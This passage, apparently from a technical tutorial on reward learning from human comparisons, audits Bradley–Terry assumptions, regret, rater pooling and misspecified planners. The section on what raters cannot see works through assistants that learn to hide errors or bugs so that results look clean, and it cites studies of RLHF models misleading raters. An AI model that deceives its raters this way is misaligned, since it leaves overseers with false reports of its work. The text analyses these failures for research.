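The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on the other options available. Suppose a rater finds a short answer and a long answer equally good and picks each half the time. The developer then adds a near copy of the long answer. The model predicts that the rater will pick each of the three a third of the time, but a rater who wants a short answer half the time will probably still pick it half the time. If the developer fits the model to choices from the three, it will score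 the short answer higher than either long one by ln 2, or about 0.69, although the rater was indifferent. The developer can detect this failure by checking whether the odds between two answers change when a third is added.

The model also assumes that the rater can rank any two options. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, describe a rater who may be unable to say whether a fast but risky drive is better than a slow but safe one, because speed and safety conflict. If the developer forces a choice and the rater clicks at random, the method treats the two drives as equally good. Developers usually discard such pairs, but Drago and colleagues argue that "I can't compare these" is informative because it shows where the rater's goals conflict.

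They add "can't compare" as a fourth reply, alongside the two preferences and "equally good", and give each option a separate reward for each goal. Suppose one drive's reward is 3 higher for speed and 3 lower for safety. With one reasonable choice of settings, their model gives "can't compare" a 94% probability. If the two drives have the same rewards for both goals, the most likely reply is "equally good", at 48%. The Bradley–Terry model, applied to the sum of the two rewards, predicts an even split between the drives in both cases.

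A developer without this fourth reply can make one of the drives slightly better in every respect and ask again. A rater who thought the original drives equally good should now lean towards the improved one, but a rater who couldn't compare them probably still can't. The richer model is harder to fit. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more goals, any model that predicts sensible replies in extreme cases has a likelihood that isn't convex, so a fitting algorithm may get stuck on a poor answer.

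### Total reward or regret

When raters compare short clips of a robot or a game, most methods assume that the raters add up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) doubt this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. One of their examples compares two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. If a scrape has a reward of −1 and a crash has a reward of −10, the first clip totals 0 and the second totals −1. A rater who adds up rewards will therefore prefer the first clip 73% of the time, although most people would surely prefer the second.

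Knox and colleagues propose that raters judge by *regret*, which is how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best possible. When actions have certain outcomes, it equals

value of the starting state − (total reward in the clip + value of the final state),

where the value of a state is the most reward anyone could still collect from there. In the first clip the car starts safe, with a value of 0, and ends in a state worth −10, so the regret is 0 − (0 − 10) = 10. In the second, the best that anyone could have done was a scrape, so the starting state is worth −1 and the regret is −1 − (−1 + 0) = 0. A rater who judges by regret will almost always prefer the second clip.

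The two models also differ in what comparisons can reveal about the reward function. Suppose a robot in a maze gets −1 for each step until it reaches the exit, and raters compare clips of equal length by total reward. Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes both totals by the same amount, so no comparison changes. But the robot now earns 1 per step and does best by never leaving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret determine a reward function with the right set of best policies, while those based on totals may not. Their proofs that totals can fail cover tasks that can end at different times, raters who make no errors, and clips of a single step, which contain no information about how the rater discounts later rewards.

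They also collected comparisons from people in a simulated grid world. Regret predicted these comparisons better than total reward did, and reward functions learned with it produced policies that better matched human preferences. This is good evidence, but it comes from one simple world whose rules the raters could understand. The regret model assumes that raters can recognise the best course of action, which is harder when they know little about the task. It also assumes that they reward good decisions rather than good luck, and so would judge buying a lottery ticket a bad decision even if it won.

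The choice between the two models makes no difference for many chatbot answers. Knox and colleagues show that the models coincide when both clips start in the same state, involve no randomness and run to the end of the task. Two complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if nothing follows them, but two unfinished pieces of work by a software agent do not.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) asks what happens if raters judge by regret but the developer assumes totals. We can work this out for the person who sleeps or stays up. The most they can earn is 0.313 from a rested evening and 0.157 from a tired one. If they compare single evenings by regret, a developer who assumes totals will infer these rewards, up to a constant:

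| | Sleep when rested | Stay up when rested | Sleep when tired | Stay up when tired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0.235 | 0 | −1.151 |
| Inferred reward | −0.157 | 0 | 0 | −1.229 |

The second row adds potential shaping to the first, subtracting the value of tonight's state and adding half the value of tomorrow's. It therefore ranks routines correctly as long as nothing changes. With the pill that prevents tiredness, it predicts the person will stay up on 54% of rested evenings, when the correct figure is 56%. That error is small, but as with any shaping, it would be larger if the states differed more in value.

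We can test which model fits a rater by showing them two clips with the same total reward, one that moves towards the goal and one that moves away from it. A rater who adds up rewards will be indifferent. Another approach is to get raters to judge the way the method assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes experiments that try this, including by training raters and rewording the question. It also reports that adding clip pairs that help fix the constant improves what the total-reward model learns.

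### What the rater cannot see

A rater who reads a chatbot's summary of a website may never see the website. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what happened, form a belief about the rest, and choose probabilistically, favouring the option with the higher total reward they expect. If the developer assumes that these raters saw everything, the inferred reward reflects how good each outcome looks to them, and a system trained on it learns to make outcomes look good.

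In one of their examples, an assistant installs a driver and can then try to install a second program, which succeeds half the time. The rater sees only a log. Installing just the driver is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and a failed attempt is worth −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −5. On average, trying with errors visible is worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 4 = 3.5, and trying with errors suppressed is worth 3.

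A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the assistant stopped there or that it hid a failure. If the rater considers these equally likely, the log looks worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −2, which is better than a visible failure at −4. Suppressing errors therefore looks worth 0.5 × 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 4.5, and the assistant learns to do it. To prevent this, the rater would need to be more than 83% sure that such a log meant a hidden failure.

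Suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose the second program works only 10% of the time, so the best plan is to install the driver and stop, which is worth 1. To a rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, this plan looks worth −4.4. Openly attempting the second program looks worth −2.5, which is its true value. The assistant therefore learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because an open attempt shows the rater that no failure was hidden.

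Lang and colleagues call the first failure *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that at least one must occur whenever the learned policy is worse than the best one and what the rater sees depends only on what happened, not on chance. For any policy, the rater's average overestimate minus their average underestimate equals how good the policy looks to them minus how good it is. The learned policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is worse, so this difference is larger for the learned policy. The rater must therefore overestimate the learned policy more than the best one, underestimate it less, or both.

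Even if the developer perfectly models what the rater sees and believes, which is the obvious repair, the rewards may remain unidentified. Lang and colleagues show this with three options, two of which look the same to the rater. Suppose an assistant can fix a bug, hide it, or report that it couldn't fix it. Fixing and hiding both produce a clean result, and a rater who sees that result thinks each is equally likely.

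| | Fix the bug | Hide the bug | Report the bug | Expected reward of a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 5 | −3 | 0 | 1 |
| Another reward that fits | −3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

In both rows, the rater prefers a clean result to a report 73% of the time. In the second row, hiding the bug ranks best, though it is actually the worst option. Even unlimited comparisons from this rater cannot rule out the second row. Unlike potential shaping, which preserves the best policy in the original environment, this ambiguity can change it.

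In general, a change to the rewards goes undetected if, for each thing the rater might see, it adds the same amount to the total reward they expect. If every such change also adds the same amount to all the true totals, the comparisons determine those totals up to an added constant. The comparisons can do this even when the rater's view is imperfect.

A rater's view of the options can be noisy but still informative. Suppose two options have rewards of −1 and 2, and the rater recognises each of them two thirds of the time and otherwise mistakes it for the other. The option that looks like the first then has an expected reward of 0, and the one that looks like the second has an expected reward of 1, so the rater prefers the second 73% of the time. The apparent difference is a third of the true one, because 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. A developer who knows the error rate can multiply the apparent difference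 by 3 to recover the true difference of 3.

Time can also help reveal the rewards of hidden states. Suppose two hidden states look alike but usually last for different lengths of time, and their rewards are x and y. After a short wait, the rater may think the first state is 30% likely and the second 70% likely, which gives an expected reward of 0.3x + 0.7y. After a wait twice as long, they may think the two are equally likely, which gives x + y in total. The values of these two expressions together determine x and y.

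Lang and colleagues prove that, when the totals are identified, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the result. How small the error in beliefs must be depends on how much the rater can see, so Hadamard's stability problem returns when the rater sees little. If a rater correctly identified which option was which only 51% of the time, the apparent difference would be 2% of the true one, and a developer who assumed a rate of 52% would infer half the true difference.

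In tests with simulated raters, a method that knew the raters' beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases, and the standard method found it in none. One of the three successes was luck, because the comparisons hadn't identified the totals. Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs this precisely, and people don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system. Paying for some evaluations in which the rater can inspect everything, and combining them with cheaper ones, may be more practical.

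### Approval and value

Even a rater who sees everything may approve of an answer for reasons that have little to do with its value. Suppose a plain answer is worth 1 and a flattering one 0, but flattery adds 2 to the rater's approval. The rater then prefers the flattering answer 73% of the time, and the method scores it 1 higher than the plain one. Comparisons can't show whether this rater values flattery or is misled by it.

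Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, explain that reward models may give higher scores to longer answers or sycophantic phrasing, and that language models then learn to exploit this. Lang and colleagues cite two 2024 studies, one of them *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, in which deceptive behaviour emerged in trained models when raters had limited time or saw only part of what happened. They also cite OpenAI's report on its o1 model, which sometimes knowingly gave false information or left out something important. The o1 report shows that a deployed model misled people, but it does not show that raters' approval taught it to.

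These findings bear on different assumptions. When a model misleads raters who can't check its work, the assumption that they see everything relevant fails. If the raters prefer plain answers but the reward model scores flattering ones higher, the raters' judgements are fine and the reward model has generalised badly from them. The evidence counts against the assumption that approval tracks value only if people prefer flattery while knowing all the facts.

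The difference affects which repairs can work. Yang and colleagues divide a reward model's internal representation of an answer into two parts. They train one part to predict raters' choices and the other to contain nothing that predicts them. Only the first part determines the score. In their tests, this made the scores less sensitive to length and sycophancy and improved the models trained on them. The method can remove patterns that the reward model picked up by accident. But if flattery does sway the raters, it helps predict their choices, so the training objective favours keeping it in the first part. To remove it anyway, a developer has to decide that flattery shouldn't count, which is a normative assumption.

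### An audit checklist

A developer can check most of these assumptions by giving the same rater a few carefully chosen comparisons. No such check can rule out that the rater has the opposite preferences and tends to pick the option they consider worse, because the choices would look the same.

| Question | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Do comparisons link all the options? | Draw a line between every two options that the rater compared, and look for separate groups | Add comparisons between the groups, or don't compare scores across them |
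| Is the noise the same for every topic? | Collect "acceptable" and "excellent" ratings, and compare the spread | Estimate the noise separately for each topic |
| Do errors shrink as differences grow? | Use two comparisons to predict a third, and include some pairs with an obvious answer | Allow for random clicks, or collect evidence on the strength of preferences |
| Do other options leave the odds alone? | Ask about the same two answers with and without a third | Collect choices between pairs only |
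| Can the rater compare the options? | Improve one option slightly and ask again | Allow "can't compare" as a reply |
| Does the rater add up rewards? | Show two clips with equal totals but different endings | Fit regret instead, or compare only finished work |
| Does the rater see everything relevant? | Reveal what they couldn't see and ask again | Pay for some full inspections, and model what the rater believes in the rest |
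| Does approval track value? | Add flattery or padding to an answer without changing its content | Decide whether the rater's preference for it should count, and record that decision as an assumption |

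## Checking what is lost when many raters are pooled

Developers rarely get enough answers from one rater to train a chatbot, so they combine answers from many people and fit a single reward function, as if one rater had given every answer. This only adds data if the raters want the same things, but if their values differ, the fitted reward function may not describe what any of them wants.

### Votes and strengths

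Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit, 40% prefer B by 10, and nobody makes an error. A randomly chosen rater picks A 60% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model gives A an advantage of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, which depends only on the share of raters who prefer each answer. But the average reward is 3.4 units higher for B, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4.

Recruiting more raters doesn't help. If the minority preferred B by only 0.1, each rater would still make the same choices, but A's average reward would be 0.56 higher than B's. Even unlimited comparisons therefore can't show which answer has the higher average reward.

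When raters do make errors, their error rates depend partly on how strong their preferences are. At a noise level of 1, someone who prefers A by 1 picks it 73% of the time, while someone who prefers B by 10 picks A only about once in 22,000 times. But a rater's comparisons identify only the ratio of strength to noise. The second person may instead be a careful rater with a mild preference, who prefers B by only 1 and has a noise level of 0.1. If everyone in the minority is like that, the average preference favours A by 0.2.

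With several raters, the noise level sets both the unit of reward and how much each person counts. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) explicitly assumes that everyone has the same noise level. Another option is to scale each person's rewards so that the distance between their best and worst outcomes is the same for everyone. No choice a rater makes could refute either rule, and each rule affects whose interests weigh more, so comparing how strongly different people prefer things requires a normative assumption.

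### The Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects raters' answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. In one of its examples, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This slightly benefits the majority but greatly harms the students who need the grant.

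They prove that, with hidden context, the standard method ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. In outline, the best fit has to predict the right number of wins for each option a, so

Σ σ(r_a − r_b) = Σ P(a preferred to b),

where both sums run over the other options b, and σ is the logistic curve. The left side is larger for options with higher rewards, so the options with higher rewards are exactly the ones that win more often.

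With two options, this is a majority vote, but with three, the ranking of A and B can depend on C. This can happen when the majority ranks the options A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Adding C puts B ahead of A by about 0.3, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Collecting only pairwise choices doesn't prevent this, since these raters never see more than two options at once.

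The ranking also depends on how often each option appears in the data. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) examined this with 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys. They estimated rewards for groups with different political leanings and computed the Borda count for different mixes of options. Changing the mix could change the ranking for 20% of the questions, and it changed the top answer for 136 questions.

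Pooling can also favour an option that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, three equally common types of rater give these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second type | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third type | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

At a noise level of 1, the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so the pooled reward ranks it first even though it is, on average, the worst of the three.

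### When raters follow different instructions

Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context on real comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had been told to pick the more helpful answer in half of the data and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on these comparisons without including which instruction the raters had followed. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

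| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Agrees with raters about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last two rows use the researchers' own method, which gives each answer a range of possible scores. The cautious version uses the bottom 1% of that range as the answer's score, so an answer that some raters would condemn scores badly. The ranges also showed that something was missing from the data. The answers explained 63% of the variation in scores when the model learned only from helpfulness labels, 53% when it learned only from harmlessness labels, and 41% when it learned from both.

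This is good evidence that the method can flag conflicting labels, though the evidence is about scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them. It doesn't show that the method recovers the true spread of opinion. Shirali and colleagues prove that a very broad class of methods can't reliably recover that spread from anonymous comparisons. The distributional model gets a spread by assuming, among other things, that the scores of two answers vary independently.

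### Noise, ties and lasting disagreement

As with the pooled snack choices, an even split between two answers can come from random choices or from lasting differences in taste. It can also come from raters who have no preference, if the form doesn't let them say so. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices can't be used to tell these three causes apart. Each cause calls for a different response. A developer might average out random choices, build separate chatbots for lasting differences, and ask a better question when raters have no preference.

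Two changes to data collection resolve this. The first gives some raters the same pair twice. In the 60/40 example, two different raters disagree 48% of the time, but a rater who sees the pair again changes their answer 0% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues show that the gap between these two rates measures lasting disagreement. The second lets raters abstain, which reveals how many have no strict preference. Neither change measures how strong the preferences are.

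### Identifying types of rater

Developers might instead try to work out which types of rater produced the data and learn a reward function for each. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove that this is impossible in general if each rater makes only one choice between two options. Suppose half of the raters like formal language and the other half dislike it equally strongly. The raters then split 50–50 on every pair of answers, exactly as they would if nobody cared about formality.

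Offering three options can solve the problem. Suppose a casual, a neutral and a formal answer have rewards of −2, 0 and 2 for raters who like formality, and the reverse for the others. Only 12% of raters will pick the neutral answer, compared with 33% if no rater cared about formality. Chidambaram and colleagues apply an earlier theorem from econometrics, which shows that one choice per rater from three options is enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of known features, that the features vary enough, and that the answers shown to raters don't depend on their preferences.

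Each simulated rater in the test had one of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. When the raters chose from three phrases instead of two, accuracy for the opposite types rose from 51.5% and 55.0% to 58.4% for both, while accuracy for the third type fell slightly. Models trained on plentiful data with the true types known reached 71–77%, so much of the difficulty remained even when the types were identifiable.

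Without known features, more types require longer rankings. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a proof that a mixture of k types isn't identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options. It gives an example with two types and four options. In one population, half the raters rank the options A, B, C, D and half B, A, D, C. In another, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. If each rater ranks only two or three of the options, the two populations produce identical data. The data don't show whether the people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D. In this example, asking the same person both questions would distinguish the two populations.

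Li and colleagues lengthen short rankings by adding answers, in last place, from a language model that has had no preference training. This improved their results on two datasets, but no rater has judged the added answers. Anything they add to identification therefore depends on the assumption that raters would have ranked them last.

According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), comparing every pair among five or more options is enough to identify a mixture of two types of rater, apart from exceptional cases such as two equally large groups with exactly opposite rewards. Even an identifiable mixture can be hard to recover from finite data. In simulations, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) recovered the true types in most settings, but not when there were many types with highly correlated scores, or when noise dominated.

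### How many answers each rater has to give

If the goal is only to rank options by average reward, we don't have to identify the types. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, work out how often each rater must compare the same pair. Let p be a rater's probability of picking A, and q = 1 − p. At a noise level of 1, the difference in reward is

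ln(p/q) = (p − q) + (p² − q²)/2 + (p³ − q³)/3 + …

One answer from each rater reveals only the average of the first term, which is the vote share again. Estimating the later terms requires repeated answers from the same rater, because p² is the chance that the rater picks A twice in a row, p³ is the chance of three times in a row, and so on. If the true difference is 1, the first term is 0.46, the first three terms add up to 0.82, and the first ten add up to 0.99.

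The error shrinks so quickly that the number of repeats has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' average rewards. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can do better in the worst case. The obvious method estimates each rater's difference within the allowed range and averages the results, but the number of repeats it needs grows with 1/Δ². One of their methods uses a random number of answers, and the average number doesn't grow as the gap shrinks.

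Strong preferences need many more repeats. For someone who prefers B by 10, ten terms add up to only 2.9. Real datasets have few repeats of any kind. Aiyer and Shao note that LM Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three each. Aiyer and Shao also assume that everyone has the same known noise level and that all rewards lie between 0 and 1, which already makes preference strengths comparable between people.

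Another approach is to ask one rater of each type about the same pair and keep only the unanimous answers. Shirali and colleagues use the fact that the raters' odds multiply when they agree. In the summary example, the three types' preferences for the long summary over the medium one are 3, −1 and −1, so unanimous raters choose the long summary e^(3−1−1) = 2.7 times as often as the medium one. This correctly shows that the average preference favours the long summary. But the raters agree only 9% of the time, and the method discards all other answers.

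### Trusting, ignoring or reversing a rater

Some differences between raters may reflect competence, not taste. A common way to model this is to assume that everyone shares one reward function r and to give each rater k a reliability α_k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(α_k (r_A − r_B)).

A careful rater has a large positive reliability α, a rater who clicks at random has an α of 0, and one who consistently picks the worse option has a negative α. Suppose three raters pick A over B 73% of the time and a fourth picks A 27% of the time. A's reward may be higher by 1, with reliabilities of 1, 1, 1 and −1, or B's may be higher by 1, with reliabilities of −1, −1, −1 and 1. As with the negated planner–reward pair, multiplying all rewards and all reliabilities by −1 leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the data can't show which raters are reliable and which are perverse.

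Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* that, if the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the only ambiguities left are this sign and the zero point and scale of the rewards. They resolve the sign by starting all rewards at zero and all raters at the same positive reliability, so the first training step follows the majority. Training then raises the reliability of raters who agree with that direction and lowers or reverses the reliability of the rest.

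The table shows how often this recovered the correct sign in 200 simulated runs, compared with starting from large random rewards.

| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 perverse | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 perverse | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten raters, the method succeeded about 99% of the time whenever reliable raters outnumbered perverse ones. It also worked in simulated robot tasks. In one, with three reliable raters and one perverse one, the robot succeeded about 85% of the time, while two of the three rival methods barely learned the task.

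These results show that the method works if most raters are reliable. No comparison can test that condition, because a perverse majority would produce the same data with the roles reversed. Hosseini and colleagues suggest external anchors as future work. A few questions with known answers would show whether the majority is reliable, if raters answered them the same way they answered the other questions.

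The method also assumes that all raters share one reward function, which matters more when their values differ. If it were fitted only to the 60/40 comparison, it would give the minority negative reliabilities and count their votes for B as evidence for A. This would reverse what they want, whereas ordinary pooling ignores how strongly they feel. If the data also covered other questions, and the minority agreed with the majority on most of them, the method would instead treat their preference for B as an error.

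### Choosing how much each person counts

Even a developer who knew every rater's reward function would have to decide how to combine them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard training involves an implicit choice of how to do this. In the limiting case where raters never err and each labels the same share of every kind of question, pooled training has the same expected effect as a *random dictatorship*, which picks one rater at random and follows their wishes. In the 60/40 example, if λ is 1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained model gives A 60% of the time.

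Rules based on welfare need more information than a random dictatorship, which needs only the raters' choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues take individual rewards as known and use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that under certain axioms society's preferences must be a weighted sum of individual ones. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Multiplying one person's rewards by 10 and dividing their weight by 10 leaves the sum unchanged, so equal weights have no definite meaning without a common scale for rewards.

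| Rule | Result in the 60/40 example | What the developer has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | A | Choices |
| Random dictatorship | A 60% of the time | Choices |
| Highest average reward | B | Strengths on a common scale |
| Smallest loss for the group that loses most | B 91% of the time | Strengths on a common scale |
| Best outcome for the worst-off | Unknown | Strengths and starting points on a common scale |

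The last rule needs starting points because adding 5 to all of one person's rewards changes who is worst off without changing any choice.

Averaging isn't obviously right even when the strength of each rater's preferences is known. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters who know that strength counts also have a reason to exaggerate theirs, whereas under a random dictatorship nobody gains by misreporting what they want.

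## Measuring how far a wrong assumption misleads

The planner that the analyst assumes will be at least slightly wrong, whether the data are one person's evenings or the votes of thousands of raters. The inferred rewards might then be slightly wrong or badly wrong. This is again a question of stability in Hadamard's sense, except that the error is now in the forward map instead of the data.

Suppose the analyst of the person who sleeps or stays up correctly fixes the reward for sleeping at 0 but assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.5. The inferred reward for staying up is then 0.423 instead of 0.235 when the person is rested, and −0.963 instead of −1.151 when tired. The predicted chance of staying up on evenings with the pill that prevents tiredness rises from 56% to 60%, and the best routine is still to stay up when rested and sleep when tired. An error of 0.01 in the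 discount factor would change each reward by less than 0.005, so the inference looks stable.

Even so, the inferred rewards get some comparisons wrong. For example, a routine of staying up on every rested evening and half of the tired ones really earns −0.18 starting from a rested evening, which is worse than the 0 from sleeping every night. With the inferred rewards and the person's own discount factor, it seems to earn 0.12.

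The stability also depends on fixing the reward for sleeping. If it isn't fixed, potential shaping means that an analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.51 might infer rewards of 25 for sleeping when tired, −12.51 for staying up when rested and 11.10 for staying up when tired. These fit the behaviour perfectly at 0.51. But at the person's true discount factor of 0.5, a late night followed by an early one is worth −12.51 + 12.50 = −0.01, so the analyst would wrongly advise them never to stay up.

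### Predicting well and inferring badly

In each of these cases the model reproduces the observed 50% and 20% exactly, so its predictions do not reveal the wrong assumption. In an essay on mis-specified models of people, Steinhardt and Evans argue that a model with the wrong values may even predict better than one with nearly the right values.

Their example is someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but its accuracy may fall below 99% if it is slightly wrong about how the task leads to the goal. If it does, an analyst who picks the more accurate model will wrongly conclude that the person enjoys boring tasks. As plans get longer, a smaller share of the actions reveals the goal.

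Steinhardt and Evans accept that a model that captures a person's goal may also better predict finer details, such as which chapters a student reads before an exam. But they point out that researchers once expected the same in language modelling, where models that treated a sentence as a plain string of words predicted the next word better than models that gave it the tree structure linguists describe.

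They also simulate Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last day. The standard model assumes that she plans perfectly apart from some random noise. A perfect planner would do the work on the first day or never, so after she has waited six days, the model assigns a very high probability to the work being worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes it on day nine, the model attributes everything she did to noise, and its estimate of how much she cares returns to roughly where it began. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Someone relying on the standard model on day six might have told her to drop the work.

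### What each planner tolerates

Skalse and Abate (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) worked out exactly which errors in the assumed planner are harmless. They call an assumed planner robust to a different, true planner if it meets three conditions. First, any reward function that the analyst could infer from the person's behaviour must be equivalent to the true one. Second, the assumed planner must be able to produce every policy that the true planner can. Third, when the assumed planner is correct, the inferred reward function must also be equivalent to the true one. This excludes planners that succeed only because two errors cancel.

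"Equivalent" can mean that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order or, less strictly, that they have the same best policies.

| Assumed planner | Errors tolerated when ranking all policies | Errors tolerated when finding only the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational (variation is error) | A wrong noise level | Any true planner that gives every action some chance and the best actions the highest chance |
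| Soft choice | A wrong noise level | Some others, with no simple description |
| Perfect optimisation | None | None |

Assuming the wrong noise level is harmless because it only changes the scale of the inferred rewards. This holds even if the noise level depends on what the person wants.

The tolerance in the last column is wider but easy to overrate. Suppose someone with the rewards in the example takes the better action 90% of the time, however much better it is. They stay up on 90% of rested evenings and 10% of tired ones. An analyst who assumes Boltzmann rationality, with sleeping fixed at 0, infers rewards for staying up of 3.30 when rested and −1.10 when tired. The analyst correctly identifies the best routine, which is to stay up when rested and sleep when tired. But the inferred rewards imply that staying up every night, starting from a rested evening, earns 2.20, when it really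 earns −0.92. Sleeping every night earns 0. If an employer's schedule ruled out the best routine, the analyst would therefore recommend staying up every night over sleeping every night, although sleeping is better.

The two noisy planners aren't interchangeable either. The person in the example follows soft choice, and under their true rewards, staying up is best when they are rested. An analyst who treats the variation in their choices as error infers rewards of 0 and −1.386, and concludes that going to bed is just as good for a rested person.

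For all three planners, a wrong discount factor or a wrong assumption about how actions lead to states can make the analyst infer a reward function with the wrong best policy. The discount factor result holds in any environment where actions affect what happens next. The result about how actions lead to states also applies when the analyst wrongly assumes rational expectations, since a person with false beliefs acts as if the world worked differently. Skalse and Abate derive both results from their theorems about changed environments. The proofs use only the fact that potential shaping or redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, which will often be true of more realistic planners too. A small mistake can also cause a large error. On their scale of distance between reward functions, which runs from 0 to 1, a mistake of either kind, however small, rules out any guarantee below 0.5, a distance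 at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

### Small changes in behaviour

An analyst may know that the assumed planner's predictions are always close to what people do without knowing what kind of error it contains. Skalse and Abate define a *perturbation* as a planner whose policy, for every reward function, lies within some small distance of the assumed planner's policy. The definition also covers sampling error, since a few months of observation give the analyst only a close approximation of the real policy.

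They prove that a planner is robust to perturbations exactly when it turns very different reward functions into clearly different policies. If two people with opposite values behave almost identically, a small error is enough to confuse them. They then prove that no continuous planner passes this test, for any size of perturbation and any guarantee short of the maximum distance of 1. (A planner is continuous if a small change in the rewards makes only a small change in the policy, as in soft choice.)

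People with opposite preferences can behave almost identically when those preferences are weak. If we divide all the rewards in the example by 100, the person stays up on 50.0% of rested evenings and 49.6% of tired ones. Someone with the opposite rewards, also divided by 100, stays up on 50.0% and 50.4%. Their rates differ by less than one percentage point, even though they rank every pair of routines in opposite orders.

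Skalse and Abate prove that we can't rule out such people by assuming that everyone's rewards have some minimum size, because shaping can make small rewards look large. For example, adding 2 to the reward for going to bed when tired, and adjusting the others to match, gives both of these people large rewards without changing what either does. The minimum would have to apply to the part of the rewards that remains after shaping is removed.

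Very strong preferences also cause trouble, though less. Suppose two people each get a reward of 10 for staying up when rested, but staying up when tired gives one of them −5 and the other −50. Both stay up on 99.9% of rested evenings and almost never when tired, but the first would rather stay up every night than sleep every night, while the second would much rather sleep. As choices become more consistent, a soft chooser's behaviour reveals as little as a perfect optimiser's.

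### Errors that grow smoothly

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a negative result. They study methods that choose the reward parameters under which the observed actions are most probable. For any record of continuous actions, such as steering angles, and any assumed planner, there is a possible person whose most likely actions are the recorded ones and who behaves almost exactly as the planner predicts, in every state and under every reward function. Yet the squared error in the parameters inferred for that person is more than half the largest possible.

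The construction puts a narrow spike of probability on each recorded action. If the record contains a steering angle of 12.3 degrees, the modelled person strongly favours 12.3 over 12.2 or 12.4. The spikes are too narrow to change the overall policy noticeably, but they change which reward function best explains the record. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, because the spikes would have to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

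Their positive result excludes spikes by assuming that both planners are *strongly log-concave* in the reward parameters. Roughly, once a rising reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. On average over datasets, the inferred parameters then satisfy

squared error ≤ (2/c) × divergence,

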